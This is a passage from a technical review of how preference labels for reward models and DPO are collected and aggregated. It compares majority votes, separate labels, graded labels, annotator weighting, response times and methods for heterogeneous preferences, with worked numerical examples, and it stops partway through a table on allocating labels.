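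With the right link function, quadrupling the labels on each example cuts the variance to a quarter if training keeps them all, but only to half if it uses majority votes. A majority vote gives information about the weights only when either answer could have won. With K labels per example, this requires the share of annotators choosing each answer to be within about 1/√K of one half. With 100 labels, an example that divides people 80 to 20 practically always produces the same majority vote, which doesn't record that a fifth of the annotators disagreed.

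Training on votes therefore works almost as well as training on separate labels when most examples are nearly balanced, but the gap grows when most are easy. Votes can then even make the fit unstable, because if a model can reproduce every vote perfectly, enlarging its weights always lowers the training loss further.

Votes are more robust because every link function in the theory agrees on which answer has more than half the support. As K grows, the vote depends less and less on anything else. A model trained on every label also tries to match the exact shares. If its link function has the wrong shape, it makes errors that more labels on the same examples can't average out. For a symmetric link function such as the logistic, the variance of the direction is proportional to the average over all examples of

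[(predicted share − true share)² + p(1 − p)/K] / N

where p is the true share. Extra labels shrink only the second term in the brackets. Suppose predictions are typically off by 5 percentage points and people split 80 to 20. The first term is then 0.0025 and the second, with five labels, is 0.032. They become equal only at 64 labels, so at the three to five labels usual in preference data, a moderately wrong link function is a weak reason to vote.

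How training uses the labels also affects how many are worth buying per comparison. Assume that the total number of labels, N × K, is fixed and that new examples cost nothing to prepare. If training keeps every label and uses the right link function, the variance is the same for any K. If it uses votes, the variance grows with √K. If it uses many separate labels with a wrong link function, the variance grows almost in proportion to K. In all three cases, repeated labels can be the better choice only if examples cost something to prepare.

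The theory allows annotators to differ in their link functions, so some can be more careless than others, but it assumes they all weigh the features in the same way. This limits its use for preference data, where one annotator may value brevity and another detail. Its robustness result does not show whether a vote handles such annotators well.

If annotators differ only in care, a team can use the formula from Sun and colleagues, σ(ability × gap), with a separate ability for each annotator. If the team estimates these abilities accurately and includes them in the loss, it regains the faster 1/(N × K) rate while using every label.

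The researchers tested their predictions on photographs. The first dataset has 108 pictures of two similar blue bird species, with 39 labels per picture from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. They reduced each picture to 25 numerical features, fitted both regressions with 1 to 35 labels per picture, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Both regressions classified pictures better with more labels, but the one fitted to all labels was more accurate and better calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities were closer to the actual split among workers.

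The second dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. Annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of them, and the two treatments hardly differed over the full set. On the 441 photographs where agreement was 90% or lower, keeping all labels again did better. Both tests support the theory, but they use simple linear models and a few hundred examples at most. Their clearest results also come from many more labels per item than preference datasets have.

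Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, study the case in which every example has one correct class and annotators make random errors. They conclude that separate labels are better when the error rate is high or there are few annotators. The theorem behind this advice compares upper limits on the trained model's error. Leaving out a part that is the same for both treatments, and measuring in units of the range of the loss, the limit is

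2 × share of wrong labels + √(2 log(1/δ) / (η × N))

where 1 − δ is the confidence level. Voting lowers the first term. Separate labels can lower the second, because each example counts as η examples, with

η = K log(1/δ) / (2 [log((K + δ)/δ)]²), or 1 if that is larger

At 95% confidence, η stays at 1 until each example has 27 labels. With three or five labels, the limit gives separate labels no credit and favours the vote. The advice about small numbers of annotators therefore rests more on the experiments than on this theorem. Wei and colleagues say the experiments confirm the advice on synthetic and real data.

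Wei and colleagues assume a different kind of noise from the theory above, so their advice about noise can seem to contradict its result that the penalty for voting shrinks on harder problems. They assume that annotators err at the same rate on every example of a class, and when annotators are close to guessing, a vote removes few errors. In the theory above, a hard problem has many examples close to an even split.

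### Graded answers and soft labels

One annotator can also supply a soft label by giving a graded answer. Liu and colleagues convert answers such as "better", "same" and "worse" into numbers between 0 and 1 and train on them with the soft-label loss, which also works for DPO. Their method's one assumption, which they call the wisdom of the crowd, is that for every comparison the average answer across annotators equals the share of the population that prefers the first response.

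Suppose 80% of a population prefers response A. If annotators are a random sample of that population, their picks average 0.8, counting A as 1 and B as 0. Answers on a three-level scale also average 0.8 if 60% of annotators answer "A is better" (1) and 40% answer "same" (0.5). The graded answers have a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.16 for picks, so one graded answer is as precise as the average of about 2.7 picks.

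The assumption easily fails. If everyone finds A slightly better, 100% of people prefer A, but each answer of "slightly better" is recorded as 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that response. This defines the phrase, but it asks annotators to predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own. Averaging several annotators' picks into a soft label doesn't require them to predict anything, but the annotators must be a representative sample.

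Under the assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels never increase the model's Rademacher complexity and can reduce it. Rademacher complexity measures how closely a family of models can fit random noise on a dataset of a given size. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. The theorem also covers soft labels from several annotators. But it compares label types on the same number of comparisons and doesn't give the size of the reduction, so a team can't use it to decide whether to buy a second label or a new comparison.

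The experiments have the same limitation. The researchers took about 80,000 existing comparisons and used a reward model with 27 billion parameters in place of a population of annotators. They then trained small reward models either on the large model's exact probabilities or on labels drawn from those probabilities at different levels of detail. The table gives the small models' accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

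| Label on each comparison | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels (a simple pick) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On held-out comparisons from the same source, the differences were at most about half a percentage point, roughly the variation between runs.

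These gains are measured per comparison and don't account for the number of labels bought. Finer labels cost almost nothing extra if annotators can grade a preference as quickly as they can pick a winner, but a team that gets them by asking more people pays for each person. Getting the exact probability from independent annotators would take an unlimited number of them, so repeated labels could add at most 5.3 points for Llama and 4.6 for Gemma in this simulation. Three or five labels would add only part of that. The experiment did not test whether spending the same money on new comparisons would have produced a larger gain.

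The simulated annotators were also unusually consistent. Each label was one of the two levels nearest to the true probability, so when the true preference for one response was 80%, annotators using the three-level scale never voted for the other, though real annotators sometimes would.

In a second experiment, the team kept the total at 32,768 comparisons and varied the share of ties. When a quarter were ties, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma, although the results on RewardBench were inconsistent. When all were ties, the models learned nothing useful, because giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly. These results suggest that a moderate number of ties is worth keeping, even though annotators find those comparisons close.

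### Reward models on comparisons that divide people

*Diverging Preferences* compares votes with separate labels on real preference data. The researchers used the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the HelpSteer2 samples that NVIDIA had dropped for high disagreement. They called a comparison diverging if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons were diverging.

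They then read samples of these comparisons to find out why people disagreed. Length and level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or weighed differently, played a part in only 14% and 24%, so most of the disagreement does not look like carelessness. A disagreement could have several causes, and the researchers agreed only moderately when classifying them (kappa of about 0.6).

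For each dataset, the team trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on majority votes and another on all the labels, treating each label as a separate example. Both models started from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it favoured in held-out comparisons.

| Test comparisons | MultiPref, votes | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, votes | HelpSteer2, all labels |
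|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Annotators diverge | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Annotators diverge with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The vote-trained MultiPref model was as confident about comparisons people disagreed on as about those they agreed on. A language model trained on its rewards would learn to satisfy one side, with no indication that people disagreed.

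Over the whole MultiPref test set, the model trained on all the labels was well calibrated on average, as the theory predicts. Its average confidence was 65%, and it matched 65% of individual annotators' choices. The vote-trained model had an average confidence of 76% but matched only 66% of the choices. The theory also predicts that training on separate labels improves accuracy, but the experiments did not show this. Vote-trained models were ahead by 1.5 points on MultiPref and 0.5 on HelpSteer2, differences too small to interpret with about 500 test comparisons each.

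Training on separate labels did not help the model recognise divisive comparisons. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random diverging comparison as more divisive than a random agreed one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and all the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.43 and 0.49. Some of this failure may come from the test itself. If 80% of people prefer one response, four annotators will be unanimous only 41% of the time, so agreed and diverging comparisons can have the same underlying split.

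*Diverging Preferences* proposes a reward model that outputs two numbers for each response, an average score and a variance that reflects how much people differ about it. A's score minus B's then follows a bell curve. A difference above 0.5 counts as a preference for A, one below −0.5 as a preference for B, and anything between as a tie. If the difference averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of people prefer A and almost nobody prefers B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 60% for A and 23% for B. Training matches these predictions to the actual distribution of labels, using separate ranges for slight and significant preferences.

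The new model was as accurate as the vote-trained one (66.4% on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2) and raised the AUROC to 0.615 and 0.582, respectively. A variant that predicts the full distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point ratings reached 0.648, with slightly lower accuracy. With scores this low, the models can't reliably identify individual divisive comparisons. But only the training data needs several labels per comparison, so a team could collect them for part of a dataset and use the model to flag likely disagreements in the rest. The researchers argue that this is cheaper than labelling every comparison several times.

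### Getting more from the labels already bought

A team can also adjust the weight of each label to the person who gave it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, bring the idea behind Khetan and colleagues' classifier, which estimates worker quality from single labels, to DPO and three related methods. They assume that every comparison has one preference that annotators would report if they made no errors, and that annotator k reports it with probability η. Training alternates between two steps:

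1. For each label, compute the probability w that it is correct. If the language model currently gives the chosen response a probability p of being better, then w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].
2. Train the model with w as a soft label, and set each annotator's η to the average w of their labels. (In practice, a running average over batches replaces the full average.)

Suppose the model gives the chosen response a 30% chance of being better. If the annotator is 90% reliable, w is 0.79, and training moves the model towards the label. If the annotator is 60% reliable, w is 0.39, so training still moves the model slightly towards the label, but the other response remains the more likely winner. If the annotator guesses at random, w = p = 0.30, and the label leaves the model unchanged.

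Cao and colleagues report improvements of up to 7 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges responses to instructions, and clear gains when they trained on MultiPref's human labels. They also prove that the procedure finds each annotator's true reliability, but only for a language model whose probabilities are already perfectly calibrated. The larger problem is that the procedure assumes a single error-free preference. Much of the disagreement in MultiPref seems to be about taste, and this method, like Khetan and colleagues', can treat an annotator with unusual taste as careless.

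Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among four annotators as the sign of a strong preference in their test on MultiPref, but they designed their method to work with other signs too. One is response time, since people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Using response time requires only one label per comparison, and an annotation tool can record it at almost no cost.

Because some people are faster than others, the method ranks comparisons by response time only within a group, such as those judged by one annotator. The reward model then learns to give larger score gaps to faster decisions. For a quick decision with gap s₁ and a slower one with gap s₂, both measured in favour of the chosen response, training maximises

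e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The first factor is high when the quick decision has the larger gap, and the second is the usual Bradley-Terry probability. If the quick decision has a gap of 2 and the slow one has a gap of 0.5, the product is 0.46. With the gaps swapped, it is 0.14. A comparison alone in its group gets the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so a team can mix comparisons with and without recorded times.

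On artificial data, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83% as many comparisons. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so it did come from the timing. With one label per comparison, this saves both preparation and labelling. However, the response times were simulated, and the model was a small network with one hidden layer. An annotator comparing two long answers may spend most of the time reading, so a real test would at least have to group comparisons by length as well as by annotator.

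## What can single labels not reveal when people want different things?

K, the number of labels on a comparison, does not record who gave them. When people want different things, this can matter as much as the number itself, because a team can collect labels densely in three ways:

| Design | Example with 12,000 labels | What the labels reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Many people judge the same comparison | 12 people on each of 1,000 comparisons | How often people pick each response |
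| One person judges many comparisons | 1,200 people with 10 different comparisons each | What each person cares about |
| One person judges the same comparison repeatedly | 4,000 people who each judge one comparison three times | How consistently each person chooses, and perhaps how strongly they care |

If 1,200 people each judge ten comparisons and no comparison is repeated, the dataset has 12,000 comparisons with one label each, so K is still 1. A dataset can therefore have one label per comparison and still have many labels per person, provided the team records which labels came from the same person.

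### How a vote can favour the worse response

Suppose each response gives each user some benefit, or utility, between 0 and 1. Response A gives 70% of users 0.2 more than response B does, and gives the other 30% 1.0 less. The average difference is

0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 1.0 = −0.16

so B is better on average. Now suppose each user chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities:

P(a user picks A) = σ(β × that user's gain from A)

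The scale β describes how consistently people pick what is better for them. (It has nothing to do with the β in DPO.) With β = 5, users in the larger group pick A 73.1% of the time, and users in the smaller group pick it 0.7% of the time. A's share of single votes is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.514

A wins 51.4% of the votes although B has the higher average utility. This happens because the logistic curve is almost flat for people with strong preferences. If the smaller group lost only half as much, A's share would rise by only two points. The larger group's votes for A already make up 51.2% of the total, so A would win however much the smaller group lost. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) make this point in *The Sign Estimator* with the same example on a different scale. They also show that, when the features follow a bell curve, standard reward training weights each person by the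 average variance of their choices, p(1 − p). For A against B, that variance is 0.20 in the larger group and 0.007 in the smaller one, so the group with the stronger preference gets less weight.

More single votes do not help, because they only make the estimate of A's 51.4% share more precise. The standard error is half a percentage point with 10,000 votes and a twentieth of a point with a million. The same is true if 100 anonymous people judge one comparison, and a soft label of 0.514 only records the share.

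Single votes, however many are collected, cannot distinguish the divided population from one in which every user gains 0.011 from A. Each user in that second population would pick A 51.4% of the time, which would produce the same votes, and A would be the better response.

### What a reward model learns from mixed preferences

A reward model sees the prompt and the responses but not the person who chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that ordinary preference learning then ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory:

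Borda count of a response = the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset

With only two responses, the one with more votes has the higher Borda count, so A wins. With more responses, the Borda count can favour one that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) adapts the result to DPO and gives an example with three equally large groups of readers. The utilities in this table are on a scale where β = 1.

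| | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who want detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who want brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers who slightly prefer medium length | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Votes won against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

DPO would learn to prefer medium summaries, although short and long ones both have higher average utility.

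The ranking also depends on which comparisons a team collects. In another of the paper's examples, with three responses and two groups of users, one response makes up 2% of the alternatives in the dataset. Raising its share to 4% changes which of the other two responses DPO ranks first, even with unlimited labels. Shirali and colleagues also estimated the utilities behind the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top answer for 9%. Average utility does not depend on how often each alternative appears. When people want different things, adding a new kind of comparison may therefore change what the reward model estimates, as well as how precisely it does so.

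Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend predicting a distribution of utilities for each response, which can help detect hidden context. They don't settle when such a model can estimate the distribution accurately. This is difficult because populations with different utilities can produce identical votes, as the two above do.

### The limit with one comparison per person

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much this can reduce average utility. They define distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves. In the example with A and B, suppose each user gets zero utility from the response they like less. B then has an average utility of 0.30 and A has 0.14, so choosing A gives a distortion of 2.1.

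If each person judges only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. For β = 5 this is 2.53, and it holds even with an unlimited number of people.

The proof builds a population whose votes contain no useful information. Suppose a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from the others, while the rest get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But at β = 5 it wins only 50.1% of its votes, and adjusting the group sizes slightly makes that exactly 50%. Every comparison is then evenly split, so a method can find the special response only by luck.

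Collecting several comparisons per person does not automatically remove the limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that it still applies to any method that rarely chooses a response that loses head to head against every other response. Rarely choosing such a response is a common requirement for voting rules. A method can avoid the limit only if it gives up this requirement and uses how one person's answers relate to each other.

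Training on single labels can still be improved within this limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats in more than half of the votes, and its worst-case distortion equals the limit. The worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as high when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β once training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Nash learning needs no extra labels, because it works from vote shares. But it only limits how high distortion can get, and if A and B are the only responses, it also chooses A.

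### Linking two labels from the same person

Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can learn from anonymous labels how options rank by average utility, even with only two types of user. They then show what a team gains by recording that two labels came from the same person.

In the 70/30 example, two different people both pick A 26% of the time. One person who answered twice, independently, would pick A both times 37% of the time. The difference of 11 percentage points is the variance between people in p, the chance of picking A. It would be zero if everyone had the same preference.

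The two labels can be about different prompts. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the joint choices of one person, use it to estimate how much people disagree about a given comparison, and add a correction to DPO. If m is the average of β times each user's gain from A, and V is its variance, then

A's share of the votes ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ''(m) × V

where σ'' is the curvature of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. In the example, m is −0.8, so the first term predicts that A wins 31% of the votes. With the variance that the method would estimate from linked labels, the correction raises the prediction to 41%. With the true variance of 7.56, it raises it to 62%. The actual share is 51%, so the correction has the right direction but is only approximate when people differ this much. In a simulation with three types of user, a stronger correction than the theory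 suggests brought DPO closer to the ideal model.

Linking labels by annotator costs almost nothing if annotators already judge many comparisons each, as they did for MultiPref. The team only has to keep an anonymous annotator identifier with every label. But the method has to use a person's answers to different comparisons to infer how they would answer the same comparison twice, so it depends on the model generalising well.

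Shirali and colleagues also examine the opposite extreme, in which one person of every type labels each comparison. An exact method then exists for equally common types, and it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one person picks A over B are e^(β × gain). The odds that everyone picks A rather than everyone picking B are the product of the individual odds:

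P(all pick A) / P(all pick B) = e^(β × sum of everyone's gains)

The sum of the gains has the same sign as the average gain. In a group of ten with the example's proportions, seven people gain 0.2 each and three lose 1.0 each. The exponent is 5 × (1.4 − 3.0) = −8, so a unanimous vote is about 3,000 times as likely to favour B as A. But the ten would be unanimous only about once in 10,000 comparisons.

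This works because the panel contains each type in the right proportion. If ten anonymous people were instead drawn at random for each comparison, unanimous votes would favour A, as single votes do.

Methods like DPO train the language model directly on the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of people, any training loss for such a method that finds the ideal model must ignore every comparison on which people disagree. A team could instead train one reward model for each type, average their scores and use the averages to relabel the data. This uses all the labels but requires enough from each type to train its model.

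They also tested the unanimous-only loss on Anthropic's prompts, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the average utility rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But the baseline had one label from a random user on each comparison, while the new method drew fresh labels from all three types until they agreed, so these gains do not show that the method is a good use of a labelling budget.

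### Asking the same person again

A person's repeated answers to one comparison can show how strongly they prefer a response, if the answers vary in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Someone who picks A with probability p has a gain of

(1/β) × log(p / (1 − p))

A person who picks A 73.1% of the time gains 0.2, and one who picks it 0.7% of the time loses 1.0. Averaging these gains and losses over all users gives the correct value of −0.16. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many answers this takes.

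They want to rank language models by average utility. This is a testing problem, but training on preferences raises the same difficulty. In their setup, a team samples many contexts, each consisting of a user and a task. In each context, the user compares the same two models d times. Users can differ in any way as long as their utilities lie between 0 and 1. The team knows β, and a user's repeated answers are independent.

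A naive method estimates every user's gain from their share of picks, limits the estimate to between −1 and 1, and averages over users. In the 70/30 example, this gives the following results with an unlimited number of users:

| Answers per user | Estimated average gain from A | Response that comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.03 | A |
| 2 | +0.03 | A |
| 3 | −0.01 | B |
| 10 | −0.12 | B |
| Unlimited | −0.16 | B |

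With three answers per user, B moves narrowly ahead. The estimate is still far from −0.16 because each user in the larger group has a 39% chance of picking A all three times, and the method then assigns that user a gain of 1 instead of 0.2. This error is a bias, so adding more users does not reduce it.

The example needs few repeats because the gap is large. When two models have almost the same average utility, even a small bias can reverse their order. For a user whose true gain is 1, the share of picks has a random error that falls as 1/√d, but the limit removes all overestimates of the gain and keeps the underestimates. The bias therefore also falls only as 1/√d. To make the bias smaller than a gap of Δ in average utility, the team needs on the order of 1/Δ² answers from each user on each task.

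Aiyer and Shao reduce this number with a different formula for the same quantity:

log(p / (1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²] / 2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³] / 3 + …

Here p² is the chance that the user picks A twice in a row, p³ is the chance of three times in a row, and so on. With d answers, a team can estimate the first d terms without bias. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of answers only has to grow with log(1/Δ). One estimator achieves this with a simple replacement. If a user picks A in W of d answers, it estimates the gain as

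(1/β) × (H_W − H_(d−W)), where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H_0 = 0

Another method computes the naive estimates, then replaces each with a calibrated value from a table before averaging. It also needs only on the order of log(1/Δ) answers.

No method can do better than logarithmic growth in the worst case. The probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. Two populations therefore produce data with the same distribution if the averages of p, p² and so on up to the dth power are the same in both. But log(p / (1 − p)) is not a polynomial, so its average can still differ between them and even have the opposite sign. The two populations with 51.4% of votes for A are an example with d = 1, since they have the same average p but opposite average gains. As d increases, more of these averages have to match, and the largest difference that can remain hidden shrinks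 exponentially.

The logarithm applies to the largest number of answers a team may need from one user, and the average can be much lower. Aiyer and Shao's randomised method draws a number for each user, usually a small one, that determines how many answers to use. The method gives extra weight to the later terms of the formula to make up for the users who never reach them. Once a user has given both answers, all later terms are zero, so the team can stop asking that person.

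One experiment with simulated users compared five models at β = 1 and varied the smallest gap in average utility. For each method, the table shows the smallest number of answers per user, among those tested, at which it ranked the models correctly with unlimited users.

| Smallest gap | Naive average | Calibrated table | Harmonic formula | Randomised method, maximum | Randomised method, average |
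|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 1.84 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 2.14 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 2.24 |

The randomised method needs an average of two answers per user, but it also needs many users. In a test based on Arena votes with a gap of 0.005, the harmonic formula with 32 answers from each user found the right ranking in 60% of simulations with 100,000 contexts. The randomised method, with a maximum of 32 answers, did so in 9%. With a million contexts, the harmonic formula succeeded in nearly 100% of simulations and the randomised method in 64%.

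The theory also treats β as fixed, and the number of answers needed depends heavily on it. Aiyer and Shao's proof requires a bias of at most an eighth of the gap. For a gap of 0.16, their formula guarantees this with about 11 answers per user at β = 1 and about 330 at β = 5. Some populations can need far fewer. In the 70/30 example, the harmonic formula puts B ahead after five answers per user, two more than the naive method needs, so the harmonic formula's advantage appears only with smaller gaps.

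The same experiments suggest that such reversals are uncommon. When Aiyer and Shao used the actual mix of prompts in the Arena data, one answer per user gave the correct ranking. Single answers failed only when Aiyer and Shao shifted the mix almost all the way to one they had optimised to mislead the naive method. In their main simulation, single answers also worked until preferences were close to the most divided setting. A gap of 0.005 in average utility is also tiny, and few teams would pay for hundreds of thousands of labels to determine its sign.

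### Would a second answer be independent?

All these calculations assume that a person asked the same question twice makes a fresh choice each time. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. Gölz and colleagues' model allows a person's answers to a repeated pair to be perfectly correlated. If they are, each user in the 70/30 example gives d identical answers, A still wins 51.4% of all answers, and every method above chooses A.

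People sometimes change their answers, as the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study often did when the format changed. A team could make repeated answers more independent by leaving several days between them, swapping the positions of the two responses and mixing in many other comparisons. It would still need a pilot study to test whether this works.

Independent answers would not settle the matter either, because they measure how consistently a user prefers one response, not how much the user gains or loses from it. In the Bradley-Terry model, a user who loses 1.0 and has β = 5 gives the same pattern of answers as one who loses 0.2 and has β = 25. Suppose everyone in the smaller group in the example loses 0.2 and has β = 25. The average gain from A is then 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08, so A is the better response. An analysis that assumes β = 5 for everyone would choose B, however many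 answers it had.

Carelessness causes the opposite error. If people in the smaller group lose 1.0 but press the wrong button one time in ten, they pick A 10.5% of the time. Their estimated loss is then only 0.43, and A appears better by 0.01. Repeating the question therefore only partly separates label noise from preference heterogeneity. It distinguishes changes in one person's answers from differences between people, but a person's answers can change because of either inattention or indifference.

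### Learning about differences without repeated questions

Aouad and colleagues avoid repeated questions by assuming that people's utilities are symmetric around the average, so that for everyone who values a response more than average by some amount, someone else values it less by the same amount. Under this assumption, the response with more than half of the votes always has the higher average utility. Many standard economic models of choice satisfy the assumption, including those in which preferences follow a bell curve.

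Bradley-Terry training can still get the ranking wrong under symmetry, because it fits one set of scores to vote shares that no single set can reproduce. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace its loss with one that depends only on which response wins. Their sign estimator selects the reward model that agrees with the most labels. For a linear model, its error falls with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times under a square-root rate.

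One test of the sign estimator used 43,834 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with GPT-4o-mini imitating 200 people who had answered a long survey. Standard training produced rankings that differed from the average utility on about 12% of comparisons, and the sign estimator did so on 8%. The simulated population did not exactly satisfy the symmetry assumption. This suggests that changing the loss can recover some of the lost accuracy without new labels, although real people may differ more from one another than 200 personas simulated by one model.

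The symmetry assumption fails in the 70/30 example. The average gain is −0.16, with 70% of users 0.36 above it and 30% of users 0.84 below it. The sign estimator would choose A, as the plain vote does. The assumption is least plausible when a response is slightly convenient for most people and seriously harmful to a few.

Response times may provide the missing information about how strong people's preferences are. Kaufmann and colleagues used them to rank comparisons, and Echenique, Fallah and colleagues use them in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) to estimate average utility from one anonymous answer per person. They assume that people gather noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold in favour of one response. In the 70/30 example, the smaller group has stronger preferences and would take, on average, 43% as long to decide as the larger group. Weighting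 each choice by a suitable function of its response time then gives an unbiased estimate of the average gain.

The method requires everyone to have the same threshold, though it can estimate that threshold from the data. This is the response-time version of assuming the same β for everyone. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on people's choices between payments at different dates, where it did better than using choices alone. They discuss an adjustment for reading time but did not test the method on language-model responses.

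Another approach uses many different comparisons from each person. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a group of methods called low-rank reward models, which assume that people's preferences differ along a small number of shared dimensions. For example, with two dimensions,

a person's score for a response = w₁ × detail + w₂ × brevity

where w₁ and w₂ differ from person to person. (In practice, training finds the dimensions itself, and they may not have a clear meaning.) The whole dataset determines the shared dimensions, so each person's own labels only have to determine a few weights. Freedman cites a result by Shenfeld and colleagues that as few as ten comparisons are enough to place a new user. A team can then average the personal scores, which is the solution Shirali and colleagues recommend for types of user.

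For a fixed budget, this approach has a clear advantage over repeated questions. If the 1,200 people in the opening table each judged ten comparisons that no one else saw, the reward model would get 12,000 different comparisons, and nobody could copy an earlier answer from memory. The model's assumption makes repeats unnecessary, because it treats a person's choice in one comparison about brevity as evidence about their choice in the next.

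The assumption also fails when a person wants brevity in emails but detail in medical advice, which a single brevity weight cannot represent. Even if ten labels show what a person prefers, they leave a lot of uncertainty about how strong those preferences are. Aouad and colleagues also tested a related method that sorts users into groups, with five labels per user. Two groups gave better results than standard training, but three and five groups were worse than two, possibly because each group had too little data. The sign estimator, which ignores who gave each label, did better than all of them.

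### Is average utility the right target?

These methods all try to recover average utility. Shirali and colleagues give a technical reason for this choice. Comparisons show the differences between one person's utilities but not their absolute level. If all of one person's utilities rise by the same amount, that person's choices stay the same, but a rule such as maximising the utility of the worst-off person can change its ranking. Under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem. Shirali and colleagues still call the choice of target a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether average utility is the right goal.

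Single votes are an unreliable guide to average utility, and also to what most people prefer. The second problem matters because a critic could say that A should win in the 70/30 example since most people prefer it, and that nobody can compare one person's gain of 0.2 with another's loss of 1.0. In that example, A wins only 51.4% of the votes although 70% of users prefer it, because people with weak preferences often pick the other response. If 55% of users instead gained 0.05 from A and 45% lost 1.0, a majority would still prefer A, but B would win 69% of the votes. A team needs to know more about each person to count the people on each side, just as it does to measure average utility.

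Freedman prefers an explicit vote to an average. Her system builds a personal reward model for each member of a jury, has each model rank several candidate responses and combines the rankings with a voting rule. In her simulations, changing the jury or the voting rule substantially changed which responses won, which supports her argument that developers should make these choices openly. The system needs enough labels from each person to build a personal ranking, but it does not need several people to judge the same comparison.

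Single anonymous labels are enough if the goal is to produce the response that wins the most votes, as in Nash learning. A team with that goal wants to know the 51.4%, and extra labels per comparison are worth buying only for the cost and accuracy reasons that also apply when everyone agrees.

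## Which comparisons and which annotators deserve a repeated label?

A team with 12,000 labels can spread them unevenly across comparisons. For example, it can label 10,000 comparisons once, then use the remaining 2,000 labels to give 1,000 of those comparisons two more labels each. The average is K = 1.2 labels per comparison, but the result depends mostly on which 1,000 comparisons the team picks. The team can also use repeated labels to check how reliable particular annotators are, by having someone else label the same comparisons.

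### Giving the next label where it helps most

Suppose a team can estimate how much error will remain on comparison i after k labels, and call this V_i(k). The next label on that comparison is then worth

V_i(k) − V_i(k + 1)

A greedy rule gives the next label to the comparison where this value is largest, recalculates the value there, and repeats until the budget runs out. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) applies a 1966 result that this rule reaches the lowest possible total error when, on every comparison, each further label is worth no more than the one before it. Under that condition, no comparison needs a less valuable label before a more valuable one, so taking the largest available gain each time collects the largest gains overall.

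Majority votes break this condition. If annotators are right 70% of the time, the first label on a comparison raises accuracy by 20 percentage points over a coin toss, the second by nothing and the third by 8.4 points. A greedy rule would see no value in the second label and never get as far as the third. The team can repair this by treating two extra labels as a single purchase:

| Accuracy of one annotator on the comparison | Gain from going from one label to three | Gain from going from three to five |
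|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.5 points | 1.8 points |
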